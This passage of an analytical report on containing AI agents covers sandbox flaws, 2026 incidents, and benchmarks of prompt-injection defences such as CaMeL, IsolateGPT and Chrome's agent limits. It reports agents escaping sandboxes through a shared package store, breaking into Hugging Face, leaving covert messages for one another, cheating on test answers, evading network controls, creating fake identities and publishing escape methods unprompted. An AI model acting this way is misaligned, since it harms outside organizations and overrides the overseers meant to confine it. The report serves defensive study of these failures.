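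AIR believes the flaw is old, which would mean it was present throughout the challenge. If so, two weeks and a large prize fund were not enough to find every flaw. Some researchers may also have kept their best discoveries for buyers who pay more than $50,000, a fifth of what Google offers for a complete attack on Chrome. The AIR flaw is also harder to repair than an ordinary bug, because the firewall applied its rules correctly. Its list of approved destinations was safe only if those destinations didn't forward anything, which the customer can't check.

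### When flaws are cheap to find

Attackers and defenders can both pay for the kind of search OpenAI ran. Defenders have some advantages, such as being able to search before deploying the sandbox and fix the flaws they find. But they have to find every flaw that matters, because an attacker needs only one.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose a sandbox has 100 flaws that an agent can reach, and a single search has a 0.8 chance of finding each one. The defender searches some number of times and fixes every flaw it finds. The attacker then searches once, with equal skill.

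| Defender's searches | Flaws left, on average | Chance that the attacker finds at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | Almost 100% |
| 1 | 20 | Almost 100% |
| 2 | 4 | 96% |
| 3 | 0.8 | 47% |
| 4 | 0.16 | 12% |
| 5 | 0.03 | 3% |

The first search removes 80 flaws but barely hinders the attacker. The later searches remove far fewer but provide most of the protection. At OpenAI's price, five searches of the Linux kernel would cost about $6 million, which a large cloud company could afford but most volunteer projects could not.

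The table probably overstates the benefit of repeated searches because it assumes that each one has a fresh chance of finding every flaw. A model may instead keep missing the same subtle flaws. If so, paying for a different model may be more useful than a fifth run of the first. New code also adds flaws, so the defender never really reaches the state in the table's bottom row.

The results in the table also depend on the defender installing every repair. If ten repairs have not been installed, the attacker's single search is almost certain to find at least one of those ten flaws, however thoroughly the defender has searched. Slow updates are therefore more dangerous when searching takes little effort, even though defenders also get better information.

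Someone also has to review the results. *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports* (Hale, 2026) describes how GitHub split its bug bounty program into a public and a private part in July 2026. An engineer may need hours to assess a report that took little effort to generate. OpenAI's system proves that a flaw is real and proposes a patch, which moves some of this work back to the sender, though the maintainers still have to review the patch.

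For an AI developer, the skill of the model in the sandbox matters as much as the skill of outside attackers. OpenAI found that stronger models find more vulnerabilities, so a search by last year's model is weak evidence that a sandbox will hold this year's. Ideally, the developer would search with a model at least as skilled as the one it plans to confine. No stronger model exists to test the most advanced one, so the developer would have to use that model to examine its own sandbox, and a misaligned model might not report everything it found.

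Blocking the agent's access to a function, as Google did with io_uring, avoids this difficulty because nobody has to find the function's flaws first.

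## Case reports: what happened when developers contained AI agents

Vercel's challenge had rules and fixed dates. AI developers also confine agents every day, in products and during training, where nobody has planned an attack on the boundary. In 2026, several developers published accounts of what went wrong.

### Three ways to contain Claude

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026, describes the boundaries around three products that run the company's Claude models. The products differ mainly in how much of the user's computer the agent needs access to.

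The chat service claude.ai runs code on Anthropic's servers, in a gVisor container that lasts for one session. The agent can't reach files on the user's computer, so the container mostly protects Anthropic and its customers from one another.

Claude Code, a tool for programmers, runs on the user's computer. At first Anthropic let it read files freely but made it ask before changing a file, running a command or using the network. Anthropic later added a sandbox based on controls built into the operating system. Inside the sandbox, the agent can read files and change those in the project folder, but by default it has no network access.

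Claude Cowork does general office work for people who mostly can't judge whether a programmer's command is safe. Anthropic put it in a virtual machine that can access only the folders the user has chosen. The user's passwords stay outside the virtual machine, and the user can let the agent change files in a folder but not delete them.

In Cowork's first version, the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, and no program outside it could grant exceptions. But whenever the virtual machine failed to start, the agent failed too and couldn't help the user fix the problem. Anthropic therefore moved the program that runs the agent outside the virtual machine and kept only code execution inside. It also moved some add-on tools out, partly because they were hard to audit inside it. Anthropic considers the first change a minimal loss of security, and both changes had sensible reasons, but each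 added software that has to behave correctly for the boundary to give much protection.

### People who approve almost everything

Anthropic's usage data showed that people approved about 93% of Claude Code's permission requests. Anthropic believes users pay less attention to each request as they see more of them, and calls this approval fatigue. The 93% doesn't prove this, since most requests were probably harmless and a careful user would have approved them too. The share of harmful requests that users approve would be better evidence, but Anthropic doesn't give it.

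The sandbox cut the number of approval requests by 84%, because nobody has to approve a change to a project file if the agent can't change anything else.

Experienced users were about twice as likely as new users to let the agent proceed without asking, but they also interrupted it more often. This supervision depends on users noticing when the agent goes off track, which Anthropic expects to become harder as agents write more complicated commands and work in groups.

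Anthropic also built an "auto mode", in which a second model decides which commands can run without a person's approval. It catches about 83% of actions that go further than the user wanted, and wrongly blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands. Anthropic describes it as one layer inside a sandbox, not a replacement for one. That caution seems justified. The security researcher Johann Rehberger claims that an attack got harmful code past auto mode about 80% of the time, as relayed by the programmer Willison (2026) in *59 posts tagged “sandboxing”*.

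### Data that left by a permitted route

In February 2026, during a planned exercise, an Anthropic researcher tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code instructions that looked like routine work. One step had Claude read the colleague's cloud passwords and send them to an outside server. Anthropic ran the same instructions 25 times, and Claude completed the theft 24 times.

On a prompt injection benchmark, only about 0.1% of single attempts succeeded against Anthropic's Opus 4.7 model. This is compatible with the earlier result, because training can make a model less likely to follow instructions that turn up in a web page or a file, but here they came from the user, whom the model is supposed to obey. Anthropic thinks a human contractor would have done the same. The 24 out of 25 also comes from repeating a single set of instructions, so it is weak evidence of how often such tricks work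 in general. But it does show that the model's judgement offered almost no protection in this case. A boundary that kept the passwords out of reach, or blocked the unknown server, would have worked however the model responded to the request.

Cowork had such a boundary, but data still got out. Its list of permitted destinations included Anthropic's own service, which the product needs to function. An outside party reported that a malicious file in the user's folder could get Claude to upload other files to the attacker's account on that same service. The software that checks outgoing traffic let the files through because their destination was on the list.

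The rules allowed this, so it wasn't an escape. Anthropic concluded that permitting a destination means permitting everything anyone can do there. It now checks which session each request belongs to and rejects any that doesn't carry the credential issued to that virtual machine. AIR found a similar flaw in Vercel's firewall, but Anthropic's was easier to fix because Anthropic knows what a legitimate request to its own service looks like.

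The isolation also prevented the security software that many companies install on employees' computers from watching for suspicious activity inside Cowork's virtual machine. Administrators can retrieve logs afterwards, but Anthropic concedes that this isn't the same as live monitoring.

### Standard parts and custom parts

Anthropic's main conclusion is that the standard boundaries (hypervisors, system call filters and gVisor) held in all three products, while the parts it had built around them failed. Those parts were the traffic checker and Claude Code's startup. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outsiders reported three startup flaws that let code run before the user had consented to anything. In the simplest case, settings in a project folder took effect before the user had said whether to trust the folder. Anthropic fixed these flaws by making Claude Code wait for the user's agreement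 before reading such settings.

ChatGPT had a comparable failure. According to Willison, the security firm Parameter Labs found that a small app in a sandboxed frame could take control of the page around it, because code on that page accepted messages it should have rejected. Anyone who opened a malicious shared link while signed in could have lost private data. The frame's sandbox worked, but the page outside it was a confused deputy. OpenAI fixed the flaw and paid $5,000 for the report.

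The pattern makes sense, because attackers have spent years probing hypervisors and gVisor, while few people had looked at the custom code. But "held" only means that nobody reported a failure, and Anthropic was writing before OpenAI's agents found flaws in standard isolation software that autumn. Even if custom code is the weakest part of a system, the standard parts may not be strong enough.

### The package store at OpenAI

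In July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's research environment broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can attack software. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full skill. An internal model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the damage.

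Each agent worked in its own sandbox without direct access to the internet. The agents needed to install software, so OpenAI let them all use Artifactory, an internal package store that could fetch packages from the internet. Many sandboxes logged in to it with the same credential.

Artifactory failed in two ways. Agents left notes for one another there without exploiting a flaw, because the shared credential let them write files. They also used previously unknown flaws to make Artifactory contact the internet for them.

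Some of the tasks may have been impossible. Of the 898, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their notes were among those 198. Most agents had already obtained the answers by cheating, but they wrongly believed that the scoring software would check how they got them. So they kept looking for a way to satisfy it, and some reasoned that Hugging Face might have the material. Unlike an uncompromised renderer, which doesn't look for another way when the browser refuses a request, these agents looked for workarounds even though no attacker had taken them over.

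### Eight weeks from the first sign to the shutdown

A longer technical report from OpenAI gives most of the dates.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Left the first note for other agents | Nothing |
| 26 May | Reached the internet through Artifactory | An internal team noticed at about this time, but the activity continued |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator access to Artifactory | Investigated an alert and let the test continue |
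| 4–5 July | Overloaded Artifactory until it failed | Took it offline and cancelled the agents' credentials |
| 8 July | Built a new message board and found a new way to the internet | Nothing, having resumed the tests on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Nothing |
| 19–20 July | Gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster | Stopped the tests and informed Hugging Face |

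OpenAI first acted against the activity about 40 days after someone there noticed a sign of it, and took nearly eight weeks from that first sign to stop the tests. The clearest missed chance was the June alert, when responders correctly traced the activity to an ExploitGym run that was using Artifactory as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run didn't have to stop. The leaders who dealt with the July failure didn't know how significant the message board was.

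OpenAI handled the first failure as a break-in to one server. It removed the shared credential from new work, blocked the weak points it knew about and reported the flaw to Artifactory's maker. But it kept using Artifactory, and the agents took only a day to find new flaws in it. Google had faced a similar choice with io_uring and removed access to the whole feature. OpenAI removed access to Artifactory in July, after the second failure.

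At Hugging Face, the agents ran code on 41 production servers, copied four private code repositories, and obtained credentials for cloud services and the company's messaging system. In under 13 hours, they went from one server to administrator-level access in several clusters. CoSAI (2026), an industry coalition for AI security, blames part of this on a database password that never changed and a reusable network key. The extent of the breach therefore depended on Hugging Face's own compartments as well as OpenAI's.

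At OpenAI, the agents used a publicly known Linux kernel flaw that OpenAI hadn't yet patched on a research cluster, and reached the cluster's secrets. OpenAI says the incident didn't affect customer data.

Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts how OpenAI learned on 20 July that it was responsible. OpenAI had found stolen Hugging Face credentials in its own investigation and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already done so because of the attack.

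### What OpenAI changed

On 20 July OpenAI blocked ExploitGym, cut the affected research sandboxes off from outside networks and required all of them to run in microVMs. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the internal model. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that this pause lasted two weeks. OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. The company says that meeting the new security standards brought "great cost and delays" to its research, but gives no figures.

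OpenAI assumed that an attacker may take over any single workload, service or machine in its new research environment, and designed the environment so that one such takeover shouldn't open a path to the internet. Browser makers have made much the same assumption for years.

Automated monitors that read the models' written reasoning weren't running during these tests. OpenAI now requires them whenever a model at least as skilled as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluation. After a very severe alert, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate is probably too optimistic, because its researchers improved the monitors using what they learned from this incident.

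On 20 September, an internal research model reached an outside chatbot through a misconfigured network service, according to DIGIT's *OpenAI Report Reveals How AI Models Escape Security Controls* (2026). Monitors detected the activity within 15 minutes, but the training run continued until about two and a half hours after the first connection. That is far better than eight weeks, but still a long time for an agent to have access it shouldn't, and it happened after two months of work on the defences. OpenAI again suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models. Eight days later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

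In October OpenAI went further and took the environments offline. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* presents this as a new approach to containment, and Campbell (2026), in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, reports that frontier models will no longer have internet access during training. This removes the permitted path instead of policing it. Presumably the tasks can then use only material that OpenAI copied in beforehand, which must make some kinds of training harder.

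OpenAI also had teams of its strongest models attack the environment, sometimes with access to the source code. DIGIT reports that in several experiments the models escaped from lightweight virtual machines and ran code on the host. They found flaws in almost every remaining service that offered limited internet access. They also passed information between isolated virtual machines through covert channels, though most of these were slow and hard to use.

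OpenAI worked on repairs with the developers of gVisor, Docker and Kata Containers, which runs containers inside lightweight virtual machines. Anthropic had found standard parts of this kind dependable in May. An ordinary virtual machine had already failed in a test by Trail of Bits, which recommends treating such agents like the patient, well-resourced groups that attack governments and large companies.

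### Tests with the internet switched on

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own security tests. According to the result Willison quotes, Anthropic found three incidents among 141,006 runs, involving six runs, in which Claude had attacked real organizations. The earliest was in April. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with the company's testing partner had left the internet available.

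Claude got into the organizations' systems with basic methods, such as guessing weak passwords. One victim merely had the same name as a fictional company in the test. In another incident, Claude published a malicious package in a public software library. Automated scanners had it removed after about an hour, but by then it had run on 15 real systems, including one at a security company.

In these cases, the boundary everyone was relying on was missing rather than broken. Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but that rate is a poor guide to the risk because it doesn't account for how many runs had internet access, or how many gave Claude a reason to attack anything outside.

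In July the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had an incident with Anthropic's Mythos 5 model. CoSAI reports that the model created two fake identities while submitting malicious code to a real software project. The model also evaded some network controls. In most of the cases CoSAI reviews, the agent used network access that someone had given it, on purpose or by mistake, rather than escaping from a sandbox.

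Anthropic attributed its own incidents to Claude's false belief that everything it could reach was part of the exercise. But a correct belief doesn't always stop an attack. OpenAI quotes one of its agents reasoning that the attack on Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized", yet the attack continued. A model's own judgment of what is off limits is a weak substitute for a boundary that blocks its access.

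CoSAI also describes an earlier case from Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview. A simulated user asked the model to break out of its container and send a message. The model did so, and a researcher found out from an unexpected email. The model then published details of its method on several obscure websites without being asked. Anthropic says the model never reached its own weights or any internal system.

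In August, a consumer's AI agent in Australia was asked to book a gym class and cancelled a stranger's reservation. The agent had legitimate access to the gym's booking system, which let any customer cancel anyone's booking, so no sandbox would have prevented the failure. CoSAI proposes tying each permission to a particular person's bookings, not just to the booking system as a whole.

### Separate sandboxes, shared services

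In the OpenAI incident, each agent had its own sandbox, yet agents could leave instructions in the shared package store that changed what other agents did. In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, the cryptographer Green (2026) calls this "the two halves of a worm", in a passage that Willison quotes. A worm is a malicious program that spreads itself from one computer to the next. Here, one half is a message that hijacks an agent, and the other is an agent that passes the message on. Green argues that all the ingredients are also present when people's personal agents use email, workplace chat and shared documents. Green adds that OpenAI's researchers have shown that models will pass on self-copying instructions, though nobody has seen such an attack outside a laboratory.

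The scale of the incident supports Green. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the message board in one week of July. One agent had doubts about running code on Hugging Face's systems but dropped them when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. But some agents read the same messages and refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

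Agents could also affect one another without exchanging messages. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a separate test on 19 July in which a different model found key material that earlier agents had left and used it to create a new administrator credential.

Training provided another link between runs. OpenAI had trained the internal model while the first message board existed, and believes the training rewarded improvised communication. After OpenAI wiped the board, agents running that model soon built another. Lampson's condition that a confined program keep no memory between runs is hard to meet here, because training is meant to change the model in response to its runs.

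A month before Green's post, the security engineer Horatau (2026) had argued for a simpler explanation in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*. OpenAI gave every agent access to one shared component with a network connection, which Horatau calls bad design and a classic failure of isolation. Horatau argues that OpenAI, unlike browser makers, didn't plan for an attacker getting through the sandbox. The security researcher Thomas Ptacek said in July that a freely available model from 2025 could have managed this kind of escape. Ptacek thought the incident surprised only people who had assumed that OpenAI's sandboxes were sounder than they were.

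Much of the record supports them, including the shared credential, the alert that led to no action and the unpatched kernel. But OpenAI had tested this sandbox, and the agents got through it by using several previously unknown flaws. Correct settings wouldn't have removed those flaws, though a better design would have made them less useful to the agents.

The configuration argument explains OpenAI's incident well, but it doesn't really answer Green. A package store has no need to let one agent read what another has written, so OpenAI could close that channel without losing anything. Email and shared documents exist for that purpose. A company can restrict who may write to its agents, but a message from a trusted colleague's hijacked agent would still arrive. Browsers have a related problem, since pages from different websites may send each other messages, but a programmer can write a page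 that accepts only a number. An agent that has to read and act on ordinary prose has no equally dependable check.

The cause was configuration, which is also not very comforting. Anthropic left internet access on by mistake, and OpenAI misconfigured a network service two months after the worst incident in its history. If well-funded developers keep making such mistakes, others will too. CoSAI recommends using a program to check before every run that the sandbox enforces its rules, for example by trying to reach the internet. This takes little effort and would probably have exposed Anthropic's misunderstanding on the first day.

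### How far to trust a company's own account

The Hugging Face incident is better documented than most because the victim had its own records. Hugging Face had noticed OpenAI's server name, as well as the same stolen credentials and outside account that OpenAI found in its investigation. The organizations that Claude attacked hadn't detected anything, so reports of those attacks rely on Anthropic's logs.

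OpenAI also let outsiders investigate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent a total of six days working at OpenAI's offices and published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They set out to understand how the agents had behaved, not why the sandbox failed or why the company reacted so slowly. OpenAI could redact their report, but they state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. METR, the evaluation organization where Wijk and Cotra work, has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

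Even a candid company can report only the incidents it has found. Green notes that outside researchers were still finding traces of agent activity on public websites in September, after OpenAI had published its technical report. The known cases are also likely to be the conspicuous ones. OpenAI first responded seriously when Artifactory crashed under the agents' traffic, and Anthropic looked for incidents only after OpenAI's disclosure. A developer that has reported no incidents may have better sandboxes than these two companies or may never have searched its logs.

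Companies also have some interest in how readers explain a failure. An AI developer may prefer to attribute it to a model's extraordinary skill rather than to an ignored alert, and a security consultant may prefer the opposite. The dates and the list of what the agents reached are less open to interpretation than either account of the cause, and are probably more useful to someone designing a sandbox.

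## Benchmarks of AI agents built with separated privileges

Incident reports can't show how much a different design would have helped, so researchers have used benchmarks to test agents whose structure borrows from browsers and operating systems. Most of these designs defend against prompt injection. They assume the model is honest but might be misled by hostile text, so they address a different threat from a model that is itself untrustworthy.

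Many of the tests use the AgentDojo benchmark. It has 97 ordinary tasks in four settings (office work, banking, travel and the chat service Slack) and 35 attack goals, which the testers hide in the emails, files and web pages that the agent reads. They count how many tasks the agent completes and how many attacks succeed.

### How CaMeL separates planning from reading

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a design called CaMeL in 2025. In their example, a user asks an agent, "Can you send Bob the document he requested in our last meeting?" Bob's email address and the name of the document are in the meeting notes, which an attacker may have altered. An ordinary agent reads the notes before deciding what to do next, so instructions hidden in them can change its decision.

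In 2023, Willison suggested a partial solution that uses two models. A privileged model sees the user's request and can use tools such as email, but never sees the notes. A quarantined model reads the notes but has no tools. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) describes a flaw that the DeepMind team found in this design. Although text in the notes can't add a step to the plan, it can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's, so that the document goes to the attacker.

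CaMeL adds an interpreter, an ordinary program that carries out the plan and keeps track of the data:

1. The privileged model writes the plan as a short program in a restricted version of Python. It finds the notes, extracts the document's name and Bob's address, fetches the document and sends it.
2. The interpreter runs the program. When a step needs something from the notes, the interpreter asks the quarantined model and stores the answer without showing it to the privileged model.
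3. Every stored value carries tags that record where it came from and who may read it. An address extracted from the notes inherits the tags of the notes.
4. Before each use of a tool, the interpreter consults a policy. An email policy might accept only trusted recipients, in which case the interpreter refuses an address from the notes or asks the user to approve it.

CaMeL's developers call the tags capabilities, but unlike a capability in CHERI, a tag only describes a value and doesn't grant access to anything. The tags are closer to the provenance tracking that Rajani and colleagues studied.

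### Attacks stopped and tasks lost

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) summarizes the original evaluation as showing that nearly all AgentDojo attacks were eliminated while task performance stayed comparable. Later tests by other researchers support the claim about attacks much better than the claim about task performance.

*SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing design, reports running CaMeL's released code on the whole benchmark. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, or 30%. SecureClaw completed 59. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested five models on the same tasks without CaMeL, and four of them completed 73% to 89%. The comparison is rough because the set-ups differed and because CaMeL's code had to be adapted to the benchmark for the *SecureClaw* run, which may have caused some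 of its failures.

CaMeL's policies seem to account for much of its loss in task success. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) ran CaMeL on the banking tasks with two models. With the policies on, each model succeeded in 18 of 48 attempts (37.5%), about half as many as with them off. No attack succeeded in the completed runs with the policies on, while a few succeeded with them off.

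Some banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and act on it, for example by making a payment. A strict policy blocks such actions because the details come from an untrusted file. In a real product the user could approve the payment, but a benchmark usually has no user to ask. The 37.5% figure may therefore understate what CaMeL could do with a user willing to answer approval requests.

Garby and colleagues built an agent, Randori, whose plans can include a step that declares an untrusted value acceptable. It completed about as many tasks as CaMeL without policies, and attacks on it succeeded in only two of 1,296 runs. In both, the user had told the agent to make whatever payment a file specified, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents, as in the earlier example of the false account number on an invoice. Garby and colleagues think no defence based on tracking data can stop such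 attacks, and CaMeL's developers had excluded them from their threat model.

Peters-Gill and colleagues also divided AgentDojo's tools among several cooperating agents and ran 949 attacks on each model:

| Model | Ordinary tasks completed without CaMeL | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | Attacks that succeeded with CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
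| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 2.1% | 0.0% |

On average, CaMeL reduced the rate of successful attacks from 12.9% to 0.2%, but nearly all the successful attacks without CaMeL were against two older models. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, so the benchmark can't show whether CaMeL makes it more resistant. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that this result doesn't mean GPT-5.5 is immune to attacks in general, since participants in a large public competition successfully attacked every frontier model tested.

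On a second benchmark, with 112 industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Most of the failures occurred because the privileged model has to finish its plan before any model has read the data. In several cases, one agent couldn't find records for the requested machine or dates and returned similar ones, and the agent that had asked for the records used them as if they were correct.

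### Where CaMeL's guarantee stops

CaMeL's guarantee covers a single agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three CaMeL agents and asked them to send a coworker a summary of some job applications. The database contained a hidden instruction to email the data to an outsider. The first two agents correctly treated the database's contents as untrusted. But the coordinating agent put its summary into a written request to the third agent, which treated the whole request as a trusted instruction and emailed the outsider.

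Each agent had followed its own rules. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, any hierarchy of such agents with access to untrusted data has this weakness. Their modified version keeps instructions and data separate when one agent calls another, and no attack in the benchmark succeeded against it.

A single agent can also have gaps in its protections. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's interpreter can fail to track a secret when the secret determines which branch of a plan runs. They also found that the surrounding program, which retries failed plans, can leak information the interpreter protects. Unlike seL4, CaMeL has no proof of correctness.

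CaMeL checks each tool call as it happens, so its policies can't easily enforce rules about a whole task. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a security team that wants every incident ticket resolved or escalated before the agent finishes, and adds a check of the complete plan before execution starts. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) had warned that some Python features make this kind of advance analysis difficult. CaMeL's restricted version of Python leaves out some of these features.

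Planning in advance is harder still for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted CaMeL to these agents. Their plans needed about 40 branches to allow for pop-ups, login pages and other surprises, compared with an average of about four for AgentDojo tasks. The adapted agents kept at most 57% of the performance that leading models achieved without the separation.

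An attacker still couldn't add a step to these plans, but could influence which of the planned steps the agent took. In one experiment, an advertisement posed as a cookie notice. The plan allowed for closing cookie notices, so the agent clicked on it and went to the attacker's site. Policies would do little to prevent this, because the effect of a click depends on the page, which makes it harder to write a rule for than an action like emailing a stranger.

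### A separate model for each application

*IsolateGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that separates an assistant's applications from one another. The paper compares the assistants of the time to early browsers, in which all websites shared one space, and cites Site Isolation as a precedent. In one test, an ordinary assistant followed a dishonest taxi app's instruction to add $10 to every fare from a competitor.

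IsolateGPT runs each app in its own process with its own copy of a language model and its own memory. A central hub receives the user's request, chooses an app and gives it the data it needs. Apps can't contact each other directly. They send the hub messages in a fixed format, and ordinary code with no language model passes them on after the user consents. Under this design, the dishonest taxi app could change only its own fares.

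The separation didn't reduce the share of test requests that the assistant answered correctly, but it took more time:

| Type of request | Average time without isolation | Average time with isolation |
|---|---|---|
| No app | 19.5 s | 21.4 s |
| One app | 32.0 s | 39.2 s |
| Several apps | 30.3 s | 65.3 s |
| Several apps working together | 24.7 s | 49.3 s |

Isolation added less than 30% to the time taken for about three quarters of the requests. Requests that involved several apps, for which isolation matters most, took about twice as long as without it. In a sample of the requests, using the models cost 1.85 times as much. As with Site Isolation, the overhead may be lower in everyday use, because these tests started every app afresh.

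Wu and colleagues also ran 1,598 attacks. Without isolation, 20.2% succeeded, while with it, 7.6% reached a dialog asking for the user's permission, always with a warning. They didn't measure how people responded to the dialog, but Claude Code's users approved nearly all of its requests, so some of these attacks would probably succeed in practice. IsolateGPT also doesn't try to stop attacks that stay within one app, such as a malicious email that takes over the email app.

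### Chrome's limits on its own agent

In December 2025, Google described how it confines the Gemini agent built into Chrome. Parker (2025) writes in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* that a compromised agent able to use every website would effectively bypass Site Isolation.

Chrome's design gives each task two lists of origins. The agent can read pages from the first list, and can read and act on pages from the second, for example by clicking or typing. An agent shopping for a recipe's ingredients might read the recipe site and fill a basket on the grocer's site, but it couldn't open the user's email. Chrome hides from the model any frame whose origin is on neither list.

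The model that plans the task may propose a new origin, but a separate gating function decides whether it is relevant. Another model, the User Alignment Critic, reviews each action the planner proposes and can veto it. The critic receives a description of the action but no web content, so text on a malicious page can't reach it directly. Parker credits Willison's two-model scheme and CaMeL as inspirations.

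Some of the checks don't rely on a model's judgement. Chrome asks the user before the agent visits any site on a list of sensitive sites, such as banks, and before it signs in with a saved password. The model has no access to the password. When the model writes a web address, Chrome allows only known public addresses, because an invented one could contain private data.

The first released version kept only the list of origins on which the agent may act. Google wanted to see how the limits affected real tasks before tightening them. Google tests the agent with automated attacks, but Parker gives no success rates, so outsiders can't compare Chrome with the designs tested on AgentDojo.

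The University of Washington paper *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* demonstrates data theft across origins in OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas. It also finds that the conditions for the same theft exist in Chrome with Gemini if a prompt injection succeeds. It doesn't demonstrate the theft in Chrome, whose critic and other checks are meant to make a successful injection less likely.

### Two rules of two

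Chrome's engineers have long followed *The Rule Of 2*, which lets code combine at most two of three things: untrustworthy inputs, a programming language that permits memory errors, and high privilege. A programmer who needs to decode images from unknown websites can use a safer language such as Rust or run the decoder in a sandbox. Chromium's developers admit that some existing code breaks the rule. For example, the process that handles network traffic on Windows uses C++ and has no sandbox by default.

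The rule dates from 2019, according to Willison (2025), in *Chromium Docs*. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) adapts it to AI. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties:

- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- C: it can change things or communicate with the outside

If a task needs all three, the agent should have human supervision or another reliable check. The invoice agent needs all three because it reads strangers' invoices, has access to the company's accounts and makes payments.

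Applied to AI agents, Chromium's rule would be stricter than Meta's. Chromium's programmers can remove one of their three risks by rewriting code in Rust, but nobody can rewrite a language model so that it reliably ignores hidden instructions. In Chromium's terms, an agent is always written in an unsafe language, so it should never combine untrusted inputs with high privilege. Meta's rule divides privilege into access and action, and lets an agent that reads untrusted inputs have one of the two.

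This makes the rule practical, and developers can apply it without new software. But the rule is a guideline for designers, and Meta reports no measurements of how well agents that follow it resist attacks. Meta also notes that users may approve a dangerous action without reading the warning.

### If the trusted model is the untrustworthy part

CaMeL treats its quarantined model as untrusted, but it trusts its privileged model to turn the user's request into an honest plan. The description quoted in *Applying Security Engineering to Prompt Injection Security* (Schneier, 2025), that CaMeL treats language models as "fundamentally untrusted components", is therefore true only of the quarantined model. The interpreter guarantees that hostile text can't add steps to the plan. However, a misaligned privileged model can put a harmful step in the plan itself, and the interpreter will carry it out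 unless a policy forbids it.

The privileged model would still have less power than an ordinary agent, because it can't see the data it's handling. But it could write a false account number into the plan. CaMeLoT labels values the model writes into the plan as trusted, so a policy that checks only where a value came from would allow a payment to that account, while a policy that allows payments only to approved suppliers would block it.

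CaMeL's policies are therefore the part that matters most for an untrusted AI. Garby and colleagues prove something close to this for their own language, in which even a "fully compromised" model must comply with the policies. The proof assumes that developers have labelled the data correctly and that the plan never declares an untrusted value acceptable. Peters-Gill and colleagues switched the policies off in their tests, as did Foerster and colleagues, so both sets of figures measure protection that depends on an honest planner. The policies are also why CaMeL failed so many of the banking tasks.

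Wu and colleagues state that they assume IsolateGPT's model is trustworthy. If it were misaligned, every app and the hub would have a misaligned copy. The hub chooses the apps and holds a record of the user's conversations. Ordinary code would still enforce the message format and ask the user for permission, but the warnings in the permission dialogs come from the hub's model, which could leave them out.

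Chrome's design comes closer to treating the model as untrusted, since its engineers expect web pages to hijack the planner sometimes. However, the critic that reviews the planner is also a Gemini model, and a variant of the critic decides which new origins the agent may visit. Keeping web content away from the critic protects it from hostile pages but not from a fault it shares with the planner. Site Isolation bases its boundaries on web addresses, whereas a model helps set the agent's boundaries. The fixed list of sensitive sites and the protection of saved passwords would hold even if the planner and critic shared a fault.

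This test changes the assessment of Meta's rule most. One of the rule's examples is a coding agent that can access and change a company's internal systems. The rule lets it work with little supervision because people have filtered out untrustworthy inputs. A misaligned model can do harm without a hostile input, so for such a model this is the most dangerous of the three permitted combinations. It also resembles the way AI developers use their own internal models. The other two combinations keep much of their value, because an agent without private data has little to leak and a person can block the actions of an agent that needs approval.

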